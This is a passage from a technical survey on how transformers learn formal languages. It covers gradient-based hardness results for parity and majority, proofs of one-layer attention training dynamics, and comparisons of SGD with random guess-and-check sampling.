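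One gradient step can exploit this difference. Suppose a linear model outputs w₁x₁ + … + w₃₀x₃₀, with all weights starting at zero. After one step with learning rate η and exact averages, each relevant bit has weight 0.21η and all others have weight zero. The sign of the output is then the majority vote of the relevant bits, so the model has solved the task. With 1,000 examples instead of exact averages, a cut-off halfway between 0 and 0.21 classifies all 30 bits correctly as relevant or irrelevant about 99% of the time.

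*Provable Failure of Language Models in Learning Majority Boolean Logic* (Chen, Shi and colleagues, 2025) states a theorem that contradicts this. According to the theorem, when the number of relevant bits in a hidden majority is proportional to n, any differentiable model, including a transformer, still has a mean squared error close to 1 after polynomially many gradient queries. A model that always outputs zero has an error of exactly 1.

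The theorem is false, because even a fixed rule that uses no training data does better. The majority vote of all 30 bits, with ties broken at random, agrees with the majority vote of any 15 of them on 75% of strings. A model that outputs ½ or −½ according to this rule has a mean squared error of 0.75. This error stays the same for longer strings if half of the bits are relevant and the number of relevant bits is odd.

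The proof wrongly treats majorities like parities. It assumes that two different hidden majorities agree on half of all strings, but two that share 14 of their 15 bits agree on about 90%. It also assumes that on almost every string, about half of the candidate sets give each answer. But if 18 of the 30 bits are ones, 87% of the candidate sets have a majority of ones.

The definition of the gradients also has a problem: it gives the learner the average gradient over all possible targets whenever the true gradient is far from that average. This removes exactly the gradients that contain information about the target. A valid approximation could substitute the average only when the true gradient is already close to it.

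Chen, Shi and colleagues adapted their argument from Juno Kim and Taiji Suzuki's proof that transformers cannot learn hidden parities in this way. The assumptions about agreement hold for parities. Hidden MAJORITY remains easy to learn, which is consistent with transformers' success on the ordinary MAJORITY language.

### The PARITY language is a single target

Membership in the PARITY language depends on every bit, so there is only one candidate rule, and a statistical query algorithm could output it without making any queries. The argument about hidden bits therefore cannot explain why transformers fail to learn PARITY.

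Abbe and Sandon extend the argument to some fixed targets. If a network starts from random weights that treat all input positions alike, a particular set of 15 bits out of 30 is as hard for it to learn as a random set of 15, because shuffling the positions turns one set into any other. But shuffling leaves the set of all 30 bits unchanged, so this reasoning does not show that PARITY is hard to learn.

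A proof that training fails on one fixed target also has to restrict the network and its starting weights, because a network could start at the solution. Shoshani and Shamir consider networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, each computing max(0, w · x + b), and use a loss equal to minus the correlation between output and label. The loss is 0 for a network that always outputs zero and −1 for one that computes PARITY, which a network can do with only n + 1 hidden units.

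Shoshani and Shamir study training in which the weights start at random Gaussian values and each step follows the exact gradient plus fresh Gaussian noise. They prove that on long enough strings, the loss almost certainly stays within e^(−n/18) of zero unless the number of steps or some other setting is exponentially large. The result holds for every sufficiently large parity, including PARITY.

A hidden unit's gradient is large only if the condition "w · x + b is positive" correlates with PARITY. When all the weights are equal and b is zero, this condition is a majority vote, and its correlation with PARITY shrinks only in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of input bits. For random Gaussian weights, the average squared correlation is below 6e^(−n/4). With 101 bits, the correlation is about 0.04 for equal weights but typically below 0.00001 for Gaussian ones. When the correlation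 is that small, noise swamps the gradient and training becomes almost a random walk.

The constants in the theorem are large. For a network with 100 hidden units, 10,000 training steps, and a standard deviation of 1 for both the starting weights and the noise, the theorem applies only to strings of more than about 1,600 bits.

Shoshani and Shamir prove a similar result for the more common squared loss, but only for a single ReLU unit. A single unit cannot compute PARITY, but suitable weights can reduce its error by at least 1/(8n²) when n is even, whereas training achieves only an exponentially small reduction. Their proofs do not cover SGD, but they conjecture that parities are also hard for SGD in a very broad class of architectures.

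### How the starting weights matter

Abbe, Cornacchia and colleagues prove that a different starting point can make PARITY learnable, as the equal-weight case suggests. They use Rademacher initialisation, which sets each weight in the hidden layer to +1 or −1 with equal probability.

Suppose a hidden unit has the weights (+1, −1, +1, +1). For a four-bit input, w · x equals 4 minus twice the number of positions where the input and the weights differ. It is 4, 0 or −4 if that number is even, and 2 or −2 if it is odd. Given the signs of the weights, whether the number is even or odd determines PARITY, so the unit's sum already determines the answer. With Gaussian weights, the inputs produce many different sums with no such pattern.

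A single full gradient step on the output weights is enough to compute PARITY on every string if the network has about n⁴ hidden units, or about n² if each unit's output has an upper limit. SGD also succeeds, in a polynomial number of steps. If the weights start at Gaussian values instead, noisy gradient descent with the same loss beats guessing by at most an exponentially small margin, unless the network or the number of steps is exponentially large.

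The success is fragile. Abbe, Cornacchia and colleagues added Gaussian noise to the ±1 weights and proved that the network still learns if the noise's standard deviation is about 1/n or less. Their analysis also shows that gradient descent fails if the standard deviation is above some constant level. It is not known what happens between these levels.

They also trained a network with three hidden layers on strings of 50 bits, using SGD and a different loss. Accuracy fell as the noise increased. The network learned something at noise levels of 0.1 and 0.2, but failed at those levels on longer strings. It also failed when the starting weights were drawn from −2, −1, 1 and 2, or when some of the ±1 weights were set to zero.

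### What single examples add

The limits above mostly assume gradients averaged over the full distribution, whereas SGD uses a small batch. Abbe, Kamath and colleagues (2021), in *On the Power of Differentiable Learning versus PAC and SQ Learning*, showed that the effect of this difference depends on the batch size b and the gradient precision ρ. They clip each gradient entry to between −1 and 1 and round it to a multiple of ρ.

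- If bρ is below 1/8, SGD on a suitable network can imitate any method that learns from samples, including Gaussian elimination.
- If bρ² is larger than a constant times the logarithm of the number of steps and weights, SGD can do no more than a statistical query algorithm.

With ρ = 0.001, the first case covers batches of fewer than 125 examples, and the second begins at some multiple of a million examples. The power of SGD is unknown for batch sizes in between.

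Small batches help because each example leaves a visible trace in the average. In a batch of 100, one example changes the share of strings with a given property by 0.01. If rounding is fine enough, the average reveals exactly how many strings have that property. An algorithm can use such counts to recover a complete example:

1. It counts how many strings in a batch start with 1. If 52 of 100 do, it chooses 1 as the first symbol with probability 0.52 and 0 otherwise.
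2. It draws a new batch, counts the strings that match the prefix so far, and extends the prefix in the same way.
3. After about seven symbols, a batch often contains exactly one match. The same gradient also counts the matching strings with a 1 at each later position, and these counts give the rest of the string and its label.

When batches are very large, the average gradient varies less from batch to batch than the rounding error, so the rounded average gives no more information than an average over the full distribution.

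Abbe, Kamath and colleagues proved that gradient descent is just as powerful without random sampling, on a fixed set of m examples, if the gradient precision ρ is below 1/(8m). Abbe and Sandon had earlier shown that SGD with one example per step can imitate any efficient learner, while noisy full-gradient descent cannot. The later result refines this contrast by showing that the difference depends on whether the gradient is precise enough to reveal single examples.

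Ordinary 32-bit numbers are precise enough. They have 24 significant bits, so for gradients of size close to 1, ρ is about 0.00000006 and bρ stays below 1/8 for batches of up to about two million examples. A statistical query bound therefore does not strictly prove that ordinary SGD must fail.

This does not show that ordinary training can learn hidden parities, because the proof uses starting weights that already encode a program. Some parts of the network calculate which query to make next, and others count the queries made so far. Certain weights serve as memory, and a gradient step writes the answer to each query into one of them. A special activation function with flat sections keeps the remaining weights from changing. To learn a parity, such a network would extract examples and run Gaussian elimination on them.

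Random starting weights contain no such program. The theorem also provides a different network for each learning method. It does not show that any one network can learn every learnable task, and under standard cryptographic assumptions, none can. Abbe, Kamath and colleagues write that they do not think modern deep learning works like their constructions.

### Slow descent without bad local minima

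The tensor networks in *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* can be hard to train even when training cannot get stuck in a local minimum, where every small change to the weights increases the loss. Each network is a tree in which nodes combine the outputs of the nodes below them. A node's output is linear in each of its inputs when the others are held fixed. Such a tree can compute PARITY if each node computes the parity of two inputs.

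A computer-checked proof shows that, for every target such a network can express, a local minimum is also a global minimum if no smaller weights compute the same function. From any other non-optimal point, some path leads to a lower loss without the loss ever increasing.

Such a path can be extremely flat. When every entry of every node is ½, the network gives each answer a value of ½ whatever the input. This setting is a saddle point, where the gradient is zero but the loss can still fall in some directions. For PARITY on n bits, moving a small distance r away from it lowers the loss by at most a constant times r^(n/2 + 1). With 32 bits and r = 0.1, that is a constant times 10⁻¹⁷, compared with 10⁻² at an ordinary saddle point.

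The saddle is so flat because PARITY depends on all the bits, and at the saddle every node ignores its inputs. The n/2 nodes at the bottom of the tree each read two bits. The network's output starts to correlate with PARITY only when all of these nodes change together, so the improvement is a product of at least n/2 small numbers. The paper suggests that such saddles cause slow learning, but it does not prove that training from a typical starting point passes near one.

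### How far the results apply to transformers

The results differ in the target, the network and the training procedure.

| Target | Network and starting weights | Training | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| hidden parity, with the number of relevant bits and the number of irrelevant ones both growing | general networks, any starting weights | noisy full gradients | no better than guessing | Abbe and Sandon |
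| PARITY | one hidden ReLU layer, Gaussian | noisy full gradients, correlation loss | almost no progress | Shoshani and Shamir |
| PARITY | one hidden ReLU layer, ±1 | full gradients or SGD | success | Abbe, Cornacchia and colleagues |
| anything learnable from samples | network built for the purpose | SGD with bρ below 1/8 | success | Abbe, Kamath and colleagues |
| PARITY | tree tensor network | analysis of the loss only | a very flat saddle point | *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* |

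The three results about PARITY itself don't cover transformers, and the Gaussian result may not carry over to them. A hidden unit in these simpler networks has a separate random weight for every bit, whereas a transformer applies the same embeddings and value matrices at every position. If a transformer's attention is nearly uniform at the start of training, each head's output depends mainly on the number of ones. This is closer to the equal-weight case, in which the correlation with PARITY shrinks slowly.

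These proofs are also hard to apply to short strings. Altabaa and colleagues' transformers failed at length 8, where the e^(−n/18) term in Shoshani and Shamir's theorem is 0.64. Even if the theorem covered transformers and strings this short, it would still allow considerable progress in training.

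## How gradient descent learns a language step by step

Gradient descent can have almost no gradient to follow on hidden parities and PARITY. For some much easier languages, researchers have proved how a useful gradient arises in a one-layer transformer and which weights gradient descent changes first.

The simplest case is the occurrence language, the set of all strings that contain a particular symbol s. The learner isn't told which symbol s is. *Training Dynamics of Transformers on Unbounded Inputs* (Han and Ghoshdastidar, 2026) proved that gradient descent learns this language if it trains the output layer, then attention, then the output layer again.

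### A one-head transformer for "contains s"

The alphabet has d symbols. A marker in front of the string attends to all of them, and the network computes its answer from that marker. Order doesn't matter for this language, so there are no position embeddings. Each symbol i has two trainable weights: an attention score αᵢ and an output weight βᵢ. If i occurs Cᵢ times in the string w, its share of the attention is

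γᵢ(w) = Cᵢ exp(αᵢ) / Σⱼ Cⱼ exp(αⱼ)

and the network's output is

f(w) = Σᵢ βᵢ γᵢ(w) − 1

The labels are +1 for strings that contain s and −1 for the rest. Ideally, β is 2 for s and 0 for every other symbol, and the attention score of s is far above the others. If s occurs, it gets nearly all the attention and the output is close to 1. Otherwise the output is exactly −1.

All symbols in the training strings are equally likely, and a string ends after each symbol with probability 1/(d − 1). The average length is therefore d − 1, and exactly half of the strings contain s. The loss is half the squared difference between output and label.

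The strings can be any length, but the guarantee concerns the average loss over this distribution, in which very long strings are rare. On long enough strings, softmax dilutes the attention on a single s, as it does for FIRST, so the network gives the wrong answer even with ideal output weights.

### Following the signal with four symbols

Suppose the alphabet is {a, b, c, s} and all weights start at zero. The network then outputs −1 for every string, which is correct for strings without s and too low by 2 for strings with s, so only strings with s contribute to the gradient. Since they make up half the data, the gradient for each symbol's output weight is minus that symbol's average share of the positions in these strings. That share is 1/2 for s and 1/6 for each of a, b and c.

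| | s | a, b and c, each |
|---|---|---|
| First gradient of the output weight | −0.50 | −0.17 |
| Output weight after a step of size 1 | 0.50 | 0.17 |
| Next gradient of the attention score | −0.048 | +0.016 |
| Attention score after a step of size 100 | 4.8 | −1.6 |
| Output weight after further training | near 2 | near 0 |

For an alphabet of d symbols, the first gradient is −2/d for s and −(d − 2)/(d(d − 1)) for each other symbol. When the alphabet is large, the gradient for s is therefore about twice the magnitude of the gradient for any other symbol.

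Attention could not have moved first. For a string with label y, the gradient of αᵢ is

(f(w) − y) × γᵢ × (βᵢ − Σⱼ βⱼγⱼ)

The last factor is the difference between the output weight of i and the average over the string, so it is zero for every symbol when all output weights are equal. After the first output step, s has an above-average weight, so more attention to s raises the output on strings whose output is too low.

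After the attention step in the example, a single s in a string of ten symbols gets 98.5% of the attention. The output is about −0.5 for this string and −0.83 for any string without s. The network now separates the two classes, but both outputs are negative, so it still rejects every string. Further training of the output layer corrects this.

The theorem covers every alphabet of d ≥ 3 symbols and any target loss ε between 0 and 1. The size of the first output step, η₁, must be less than (d − 1)/2, and the size of the attention step must be greater than (20(d − 1)²/η₁) ln(8d/ε). After at least 4d ln(16d/ε) further output steps of size 1, the loss is below ε. For four symbols, η₁ = 1 and a target loss of 0.01, the attention step must exceed about 1,450, and 141 further output steps are enough. The attention step is so large because the gradient is small and the proof updates attention only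 once.

### Why other training orders fail

If only attention is trainable, the output weights are fixed before s is known. Suppose s has the lowest output weight. If this weight is at least 1, the output is never negative, so the network accepts every string. If it is below 1, adding copies of s to a string can't raise the average from below 1 to 1 or more. The network therefore misclassifies either the original string or the string with s added, whatever its attention scores.

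If only the output layer is trainable, the difficult target is the symbol s with the lowest attention score. A single s in a string of more than d symbols gets at most 1/(d + 1) of the attention. A large output weight could make up for this, but it would produce a very large output on strings made only of s.

This second failure depends on the squared loss. With uniform attention, an output weight of 1,000 for s and 0 for everything else gives the correct sign on every string of up to 999 symbols. But the output for the one-symbol string s is 999 instead of 1, which makes the squared loss very large. The proof therefore shows that the loss stays above a constant, but not that the model must misclassify any strings.

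Fixed attention can be sufficient with d heads, because each head can attend to a different symbol and the output layer only has to choose the right one. Han and Ghoshdastidar proved that fewer than some constant times √d heads are not enough if the output weights have limited size.

They also ruled out taking one attention step first and then training the output layer for any length of time. The proof starts from uniform attention and arbitrary output weights. The step's changes to each possible target's own attention score add up to zero over all d targets, because output weights chosen without knowing the target cannot favour every symbol at once. For at least one target, the step therefore fails to raise the right score, leaving the output layer with much the same problem as before. This result also concerns the squared loss, and it guarantees a loss of at least only 1/6,912. Experiments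 give a better idea of how poorly this order performs, with an average accuracy of 76% for 50 symbols.

### How many strings training needs

The example used exact averages over all strings. With a finite sample, a number of strings proportional to d ln d is enough for the first two steps. A typical symbol's average share is about 1/d, and s leads by about the same amount. The sample must be large enough to estimate all d shares so precisely that no other symbol overtakes s by chance. The last phase needs a fresh sample of size proportional to (ln d)/ε. The constants are unspecified, and nobody has shown that d ln d strings are necessary.

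A learner that examines strings individually needs far fewer of them. It can eliminate any symbol that is missing from a positive string or present in a negative one. With 50 symbols, each string eliminates a given wrong candidate with probability 0.34, so 20 strings eliminate all 49 wrong candidates about 99% of the time. Working with averages makes gradient descent less efficient here too, but the loss of efficiency is small compared with that for hidden parities.

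### Even pairs: attention learns to compare two symbols

To recognise even pairs, a network has to compare the first and last symbols. In *How Transformers Learn Regular Language Recognition*, Huang, Liang and Yang (2025) studied a one-layer transformer trained on all strings of a's and b's up to a maximum length L. Every combination of symbol and position has its own embedding, at right angles to all the others. The last symbol attends to the whole string, and each pair of last symbol and attended symbol has its own attention score. Training uses the logistic loss (cross-entropy for labels of +1 and −1) and weights every length equally.

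All weights start at zero. During the first phase, the output weights have learning rate η and the attention weights have the larger rate ηλ, where λ also divides the attention scores before softmax. Afterwards both rates are η. Huang and colleagues justify this schedule as an approximation of Adam or of a decaying learning rate.

The first useful signal comes from strings of length one. In longer strings, each symbol at each position occurs equally often with each label, so their contributions to the output gradient cancel. A string of length one always belongs to the language, since its first symbol is also its last. The first step therefore raises the output weight of the first position by η/4, for both a and b, and changes nothing else.

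Now every string gets a slightly positive output. This is wrong for strings whose ends differ, and training responds in two ways:

- Attention to the first position grows when its symbol matches the last one and shrinks when it does not.
- The output weights of all later positions become negative. The weight of the second position falls fastest, because more strings have a second position than a third or fourth.

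By the end of the first phase, attention is weighted toward the first position if a string's first and last symbols match, and toward the second position if they differ. An output layer with weight +1 for the first position and −1 for the second would then classify every training string correctly, though the output weights learned so far may not.

### The maximum-margin separator

In the second phase, attention hardly changes and the output layer learns to use the difference. Suppose that in strings of two symbols, attention gives 60% to the first position and 40% to the second when the ends agree, and the reverse when they differ. The output weights u₁ and u₂ separate the classes with a margin of at least 1 if

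0.6u₁ + 0.4u₂ ≥ 1 and 0.4u₁ + 0.6u₂ ≤ −1

The smallest weights that satisfy both conditions are u₁ = 5 and u₂ = −5. They point in the maximum-margin direction, which keeps the closest string as far as possible from the boundary for weights of a given total size.

The loss doesn't explicitly favor this direction, so researchers call the preference an implicit bias of gradient descent. Once the network classifies every string correctly, larger output weights always reduce the logistic loss, so the weights keep growing. Strings close to the boundary dominate the gradient: a string with a margin of 3 contributes about 19 times as much as one with a margin of 6. Training therefore keeps turning the weights in the direction that increases the margins of the closest strings.

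Huang and colleagues proved that the output weights come close to this direction and that their size grows at least in proportion to log t, where t is the number of steps. If attention were completely fixed, the margins would grow like log t and the loss would fall like exp(−log t), or 1/t. The paper's summary gives this 1/t rate, but its theorem has the weaker bound

loss ≤ constant × L‖u\*‖² / (η√t)

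where u\* is the smallest set of weights with a margin of 1. The bound holds only up to a final step T proportional to λ^(2/3)/(ηL). The paper concludes that a large enough λ makes the loss as small as desired. This does not follow, because the theorem also requires η to be at most proportional to λ^(−2/3). At step T, the bound is then no smaller for a large λ than for a small one.

The evidence that the loss becomes small is therefore experimental. With L = 6, η = 0.1 and λ = 2, Huang and colleagues found that the loss fell rapidly and the weights changed as predicted. They also used the same model to learn PARITY through written intermediate steps.

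### Finding two hidden bits

Sparse parity instead requires attention to find the relevant positions. *Transformers Provably Learn Sparse XOR with Polylogarithmic Parameters* (Han and Ghoshdastidar, 2025) analyses the parity of two hidden bits in a string of n bits. Each bit xᵢ is +1 or −1, and the label is −xᵢxⱼ for the hidden positions i and j.

The transformer has one layer and two heads, and only attention is trainable. Each head computes a weighted average of the bits, and the output is minus the product of the two averages. The network solves the task if one head attends to i and the other to j. If both attended to i, the output would be −1 for every string, since xᵢ² is 1.

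Each position has a fixed random embedding with m entries. A head's score for a position is the dot product of this embedding with the head's trainable query vector. The two heads' query vectors start as negatives of each other, so if position i scores slightly higher than position j in one head, it scores slightly lower than j in the other.

At the start, attention is nearly uniform, so the product of the averages contains every pair of bits with a coefficient of about 2/n². Only the hidden pair, at positions i and j, correlates with the label, so the gradient pushes both heads towards those positions with a strength of order 1/n². The other positions get a smaller push because their embeddings overlap slightly with those of i and j.

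One step with a learning rate of at least m^(3/2)n² turns this faint preference into almost complete attention, and the opposite starting vectors make the heads attend to different bits. For n = 30 and m = 20, as in one of the experiments, this minimum is about 80,000. The heads also specialised with a learning rate of 2, but gradually.

The theorem requires m to be at least (log n)⁴ and covers finite samples of at least mn⁴ strings. For 100 bits, the minimum is about 45 billion strings. In experiments with 40 to 600 bits and at most 10,000 training strings, the number needed grew roughly in proportion to n.

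Fixing the output as a product builds in much of the solution, because the network only has to find the bits, not learn how to combine them. For three hidden bits, a network with three heads and a fixed product learned quickly at lengths 40 and 100. With six heads and a trainable output network, some runs succeeded at length 40, but at length 100 training converged only with the largest embeddings tested.

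A transformer can compute sparse parity without using attention to find the relevant bits. *Progressive distillation induces an implicit curriculum* (2024) describes two one-layer transformers that compute it. In one, attention selects the relevant bits and a two-layer feed-forward network computes their parity. In the other, attention is uniform, and a three-layer feed-forward network both selects the bits and computes their parity.

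### Whether attention or the output layer learns first

Han and Ghoshdastidar conclude that attention lags behind the output layer, while Huang and colleagues describe rapid growth of attention followed by slow growth of the output layer. The two accounts are compatible because attention starts changing after the output layer does but settles before it. The late start also appears in the even-pairs proof, where the output weight of the first position has moved after the first step but all attention scores are still zero.

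Several choices in the set-up affect this order:

- **Starting weights.** With one head and all weights at zero, attention has no gradient until the output layer has moved. Random output weights can give it a weak signal from the start, especially with several heads.
- **Learning rates.** The even-pairs schedule speeds up attention early and slows it down later, which helps to separate the two phases.
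- **Loss.** For the occurrence language, the squared loss has its optimum near an output weight of 2. The logistic loss has no finite optimum once the classes are separable, so the output layer is still growing long after attention has settled.
- **Trainable parts.** In the proof for two hidden bits, attention learns first because nothing else can learn. The fixed product already supplies the information that the output layer has to learn in the other two cases.

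When both layers train together on the occurrence language with 50 symbols, the output weights separate first. Attention starts to move noticeably at step 31 and has nearly settled by step 127. The output weight of s overshoots its ideal value, then comes back down as attention settles. The three-phase proof reproduces this order but cannot explain the overshoot, because it trains only one layer at a time.

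### How far the proofs reach

All three proofs cover one-layer transformers trained with gradients over the full distribution or a large batch, so they leave out the noise of small batches. They also merge weights that are separate in a real transformer. In the occurrence model, the query and key matrices become one list of attention scores, and the value matrix and output layer become one list of output weights. Han and Ghoshdastidar note that the training dynamics are different when the matrices are kept separate.

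The languages are also very easy. The even-pairs proof does not cover strings longer than L, because the model has a separate embedding for each position only up to L.

Some proofs train the layers in separate phases for convenience, but this isn't necessary. *Transformers Trained via Gradient Descent Can Provably Learn a Class of Teacher* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) analyses a one-layer transformer whose attention and value weights change together at every step. It proves that the excess loss falls in proportion to 1/t, where t is the number of training steps, with matching upper and lower bounds. However, the inputs are random real-valued vectors, the attention depends only on position, and the tasks, such as averaging the vectors at certain fixed positions, are not formal languages.

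Han and Ghoshdastidar tested several training orders from random starting weights, including on tasks their theorem does not cover. The OR task accepts strings containing at least one of two unknown symbols, and the AND task accepts strings containing both. The table shows average accuracy over 50 runs.

| Training order | Occurrence | OR | AND | Even pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both layers together | 100% | 100% | 99% | 100% |
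| Attention only | 50% | 50% | 94% | 51% |
| Output only | 86% | 85% | 75% | 50% |
| Attention, then output | 76% | 75% | 91% | 50% |
| Output, then attention | 100% | 78% | 87% | 50% |
| Output, attention, output | 100% | 100% | 93% | 100% |

The three-phase order also matched joint training on two tasks outside formal languages: predicting the next symbol from a pair that occurred earlier in the input, and regression on one relevant position. The even-pairs results don't measure performance on new strings, because the researchers trained and tested on the same 2,046 strings, all those of up to ten symbols.

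Two steps were enough for perfect accuracy on the occurrence language only because the first output step was larger than the theorem allows. That step raised the output weight of s to about 1.33, and any value above 1 makes the output positive when s has nearly all the attention. In the theorem, this weight stays below 1 until the final phase.

AND is the exception to the usual order. The network had four heads, which started in two pairs with opposite weights, and the attention phase lasted 1,250 steps because one step was not enough. Training attention alone worked about as well as the three-phase order, probably because some heads already gave more attention to one of the two symbols at the start. Only joint training reliably directed one head to each symbol. In the three-phase order, the second head often gave its symbol little more attention than it gave the irrelevant symbols. When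 all weights started at zero, the four heads stayed identical during training, and accuracy fell to 68%.

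## Separating the optimiser's effect from the architecture's

When several functions fit the training data, transformers tend to learn one with low sensitivity. Gradient descent may steer training towards such functions. Alternatively, most weight settings that fit the data may compute low-sensitivity functions, so that almost any search method would find one. In the first case, a different optimiser could change what a transformer learns, but in the second case, the architecture or the data would have to change.

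### Fitting the data by random guessing

Researchers separate the optimiser's effect from the architecture's by replacing training with guess-and-check. They draw all the weights at random, and redraw them until the network labels every training example correctly. This procedure doesn't favour any of the networks that fit. If SGD produces each function about as often as guess-and-check does, the bias towards simple functions comes from the architecture and not from SGD.

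Suppose that out of every million random networks, 90 compute a simple rule that fits the data and 10 compute a complicated rule that also fits. Guess-and-check then returns the simple rule 90% of the time. If SGD returns it 99.9% of the time, SGD adds a preference of its own. In general, for a function f that fits the training set S,

P(f | S) = P(f) / P(S)

where P(f) is the probability that random weights compute f, and P(S) is the probability that they fit S at all.

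Direct sampling works only for very small training sets. If randomly drawn networks labelled examples by coin flips, about one in 4.3 billion would fit a training set of 32 examples.

### Results from small image classifiers

In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020), Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues avoided this limit by approximating P(f | S) with a method that is exact for infinitely wide networks. They also trained a network with two hidden layers a million times on 10,000 images of handwritten digits to tell even digits from odd ones, and recorded how each trained network labelled 100 test images.

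There are about 10³⁰ ways to label 100 images, but a few dozen of them accounted for 90% of the results under either SGD or random sampling. The average error was 1.88% for SGD and 1.61% for random sampling. Labellings that both methods found made up 97.7% of SGD's results and 99.96% of the random sampler's. Mingard and colleagues concluded that the preference for these few labellings comes mainly from the architecture and that SGD has a secondary effect.

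Ping-yeh Chiang and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in 2023 by running guess-and-check on small networks. Under their proposed volume hypothesis, settings that generalise well fill much more of the weight space than settings that fit the data but generalise badly.

Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, attributed that result to poor starting weights. Chiang and colleagues had drawn every weight uniformly between −1 and 1. Such weights make the outputs so large that the loss almost vanishes once the network classifies the training images correctly, and SGD stops improving it. With these starting weights and 16 training images of the digits 0 and 7, SGD averaged 83.6% accuracy on test images and guess-and-check averaged 82.8%. With standard, smaller starting weights, SGD reached 96.3%, while guess-and-check hardly changed.

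Peleg and Hein also started SGD from networks that guess-and-check had found. These networks already fitted the training data, but further training improved their test accuracy in almost all cases. Widening the networks improved the results of SGD but not those of guess-and-check, which suggests an effect of the optimiser. Adding layers worsened the results of guess-and-check and either worsened those of SGD or left them unchanged. Peleg and Hein attribute this to the architecture.

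The amount of data may explain part of the disagreement, since Peleg and Hein used at most 32 training images. In *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) used up to 600, with networks whose weights are all +1 or −1. They estimated how many weight settings give each test accuracy, using a random walk from statistical physics that flips a few weights at a time and moves away from accuracy levels it has already visited often. The table shows test accuracy for their basic network on handwritten digits (MNIST) and pictures of clothing (Fashion-MNIST).

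| Training images | Digits, random sampling | Digits, gradient descent | Clothing, random sampling | Clothing, gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 31.7% | 58.8% |
| 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 62.1% | 76.5% |
| 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 67.3% | 76.4% |

The gap shrinks as the training set grows, and Pakman and colleagues conclude that this resolves the conflict. The error rates support this less clearly. On clothing, random sampling made 1.7 times as many errors as gradient descent with 30 training images and 1.4 times as many with 600, but on digits the ratio rose from 1.7 to 2.2.

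There is also a theoretical reason why random sampling can generalise. Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, consider a ReLU network of width W and depth D learning a function that a smaller network of width w and depth d can compute. The large network can contain the small one in very many ways, so these copies fill much of the space of weights that fit the data. The error of a randomly sampled network that fits the data is therefore at most about wdWD/n for n training examples, ignoring logarithmic factors. The large network has about W²D weights, so this bound can be small even when there are more weights than examples. The result does not show that SGD behaves like random sampling.

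### What random transformers compute

None of these experiments used a transformer. They used small networks, nearly all of them on images. *From Expressivity to Sample Complexity* (Rizvi-Martel, Bhattamishra and colleagues, 2026) noted that nobody had yet run a comparable experiment on length generalisation in transformers. The closest evidence for formal languages comes from transformers with random weights.

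In their study of sparse functions, Bhattamishra and colleagues drew the weights of transformers and LSTMs uniformly between −10 and 10, and estimated each network's sensitivity, meaning how often flipping one bit of a 20-bit string changed the output. For a function with random answers, a flip changes the output half the time. For most of the random transformers, it did so very rarely, and for LSTMs more often. With the smaller starting weights usual in practice, both architectures had low sensitivity, and the transformers' was lower.

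Guess-and-check with transformers would therefore favour low-sensitivity functions. Bhattamishra and colleagues extend this conclusion to trained transformers by relying on the close match that Mingard and colleagues found between guess-and-check and gradient descent in other architectures.

*Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* counts the strings on which no single flip changes the answer. PARITY has none. A random transformer with L layers and vectors of d entries almost surely has at least

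n^((d − 1)/(2L) − 5)

such strings of length n, once n is large enough. With two layers and d = 128, the exponent is 26.75. Up to a length of about 200, this is more strings than exist, so for such a network the bound can hold only for longer ones. The experiments fill part of this gap. At the lengths tested, sensitivities were heavily skewed towards zero under four different ways of drawing the weights, and transformers trained on PARITY still did not reach the correct pattern.

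Even so, training can reach functions that random weights almost never compute. Hahn and Rofin, for example, trained transformers that were accurate on PARITY at lengths up to 30. Gradient descent is a far better search method than random sampling, but the two may still tend to find much the same functions among those that fit the training data.

### How many strings guess-and-check needs

Rizvi-Martel and colleagues proved how many random strings guess-and-check needs to learn a language with a C-RASP program. A program with m variables translates into a narrow transformer of width about 2m. A wider transformer computes the same function if some of its weights match the narrow one's and others are zero, which stops the surplus parts from interfering. The remaining weights can take any value.

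If M weights are constrained in this way and each weight has Q possible values, a random draw succeeds with probability at least Q^(−M). The error on new strings from the same distribution is then below ε, with probability at least 1 − δ, if the number of training strings is at least

(M log Q + 3 log(2/δ)) / ε

For a fixed program, M grows in proportion to the number of layers times the width. The total number of weights grows with the square of the width, so the bound is better than one that counts every weight.

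The bound is still very loose. Their example is a program with nine variables for balanced round brackets, which they translate into a transformer with at least seven layers. For a network of width 128 with 16-bit weights and a target error of 1%, the formula requires more than 90 million strings. Bhattamishra, Ahuja and Goyal's transformers learned to balance two kinds of bracket separately from a training set of about 10,000 strings, although they had labels at every position.

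Henry and colleagues derived related bounds and compared their predictions with results from transformers trained by Adam. One task was to detect whether a string contained every symbol of an alphabet of 10 to 20 symbols. If a learner may return any network that fits the training strings, the bound on the number of strings grows with the square of the trained network's width. For guess-and-check, the bound grows only in proportion to that width and depends more on the size of the smallest network that can do the task.

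In the experiments, harder tasks required more and longer strings. The size of the trained network had little effect, less than the guess-and-check bound allows. This pattern fits random sampling, but an optimiser that is itself biased towards simple rules could also produce it.

### Weight growth and attention

Guess-and-check draws weights from a fixed distribution, whereas training can make them much larger. *Effects of Parameter Norm Growth During Transformer Training* (Merrill, Ramanujan and colleagues, 2020) reports that the overall size of the weights grew during training in transformer language models, including Google's T5. It also proves that a transformer whose weights keep growing approaches a saturated network, which splits its attention equally among the highest-scoring positions (average-hard attention).

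Suppose three positions have scores of 1, 1 and 0. Softmax gives them 42%, 42% and 16% of the attention. If all the scores are ten times larger, the first two positions get almost exactly half each and the third gets 0.002%. Since each score is the product of a query and a key, doubling both the query and key weight matrices makes the scores four times larger.

Saturated networks can compute fewer functions than transformers in general, so weight growth narrows what training is likely to find. They can still count, however. Merrill and colleagues found that some heads in a saturated transformer focused on a few nearby positions, while others averaged over the whole input, as a transformer needs to do for MAJORITY. Saturation is the limit as weights grow to infinity, but real training stops at finite weights, and weight decay counteracts their growth.

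Weight growth during training would complicate a guess-and-check experiment on transformers. In Peleg and Hein's ReLU networks, multiplying a layer's weights by a positive constant leaves every classification unchanged, but multiplying a transformer's queries and keys changes how it distributes attention. The experiment's result would therefore depend on the size of the random weights, and weights drawn at their usual starting size might represent trained transformers poorly.

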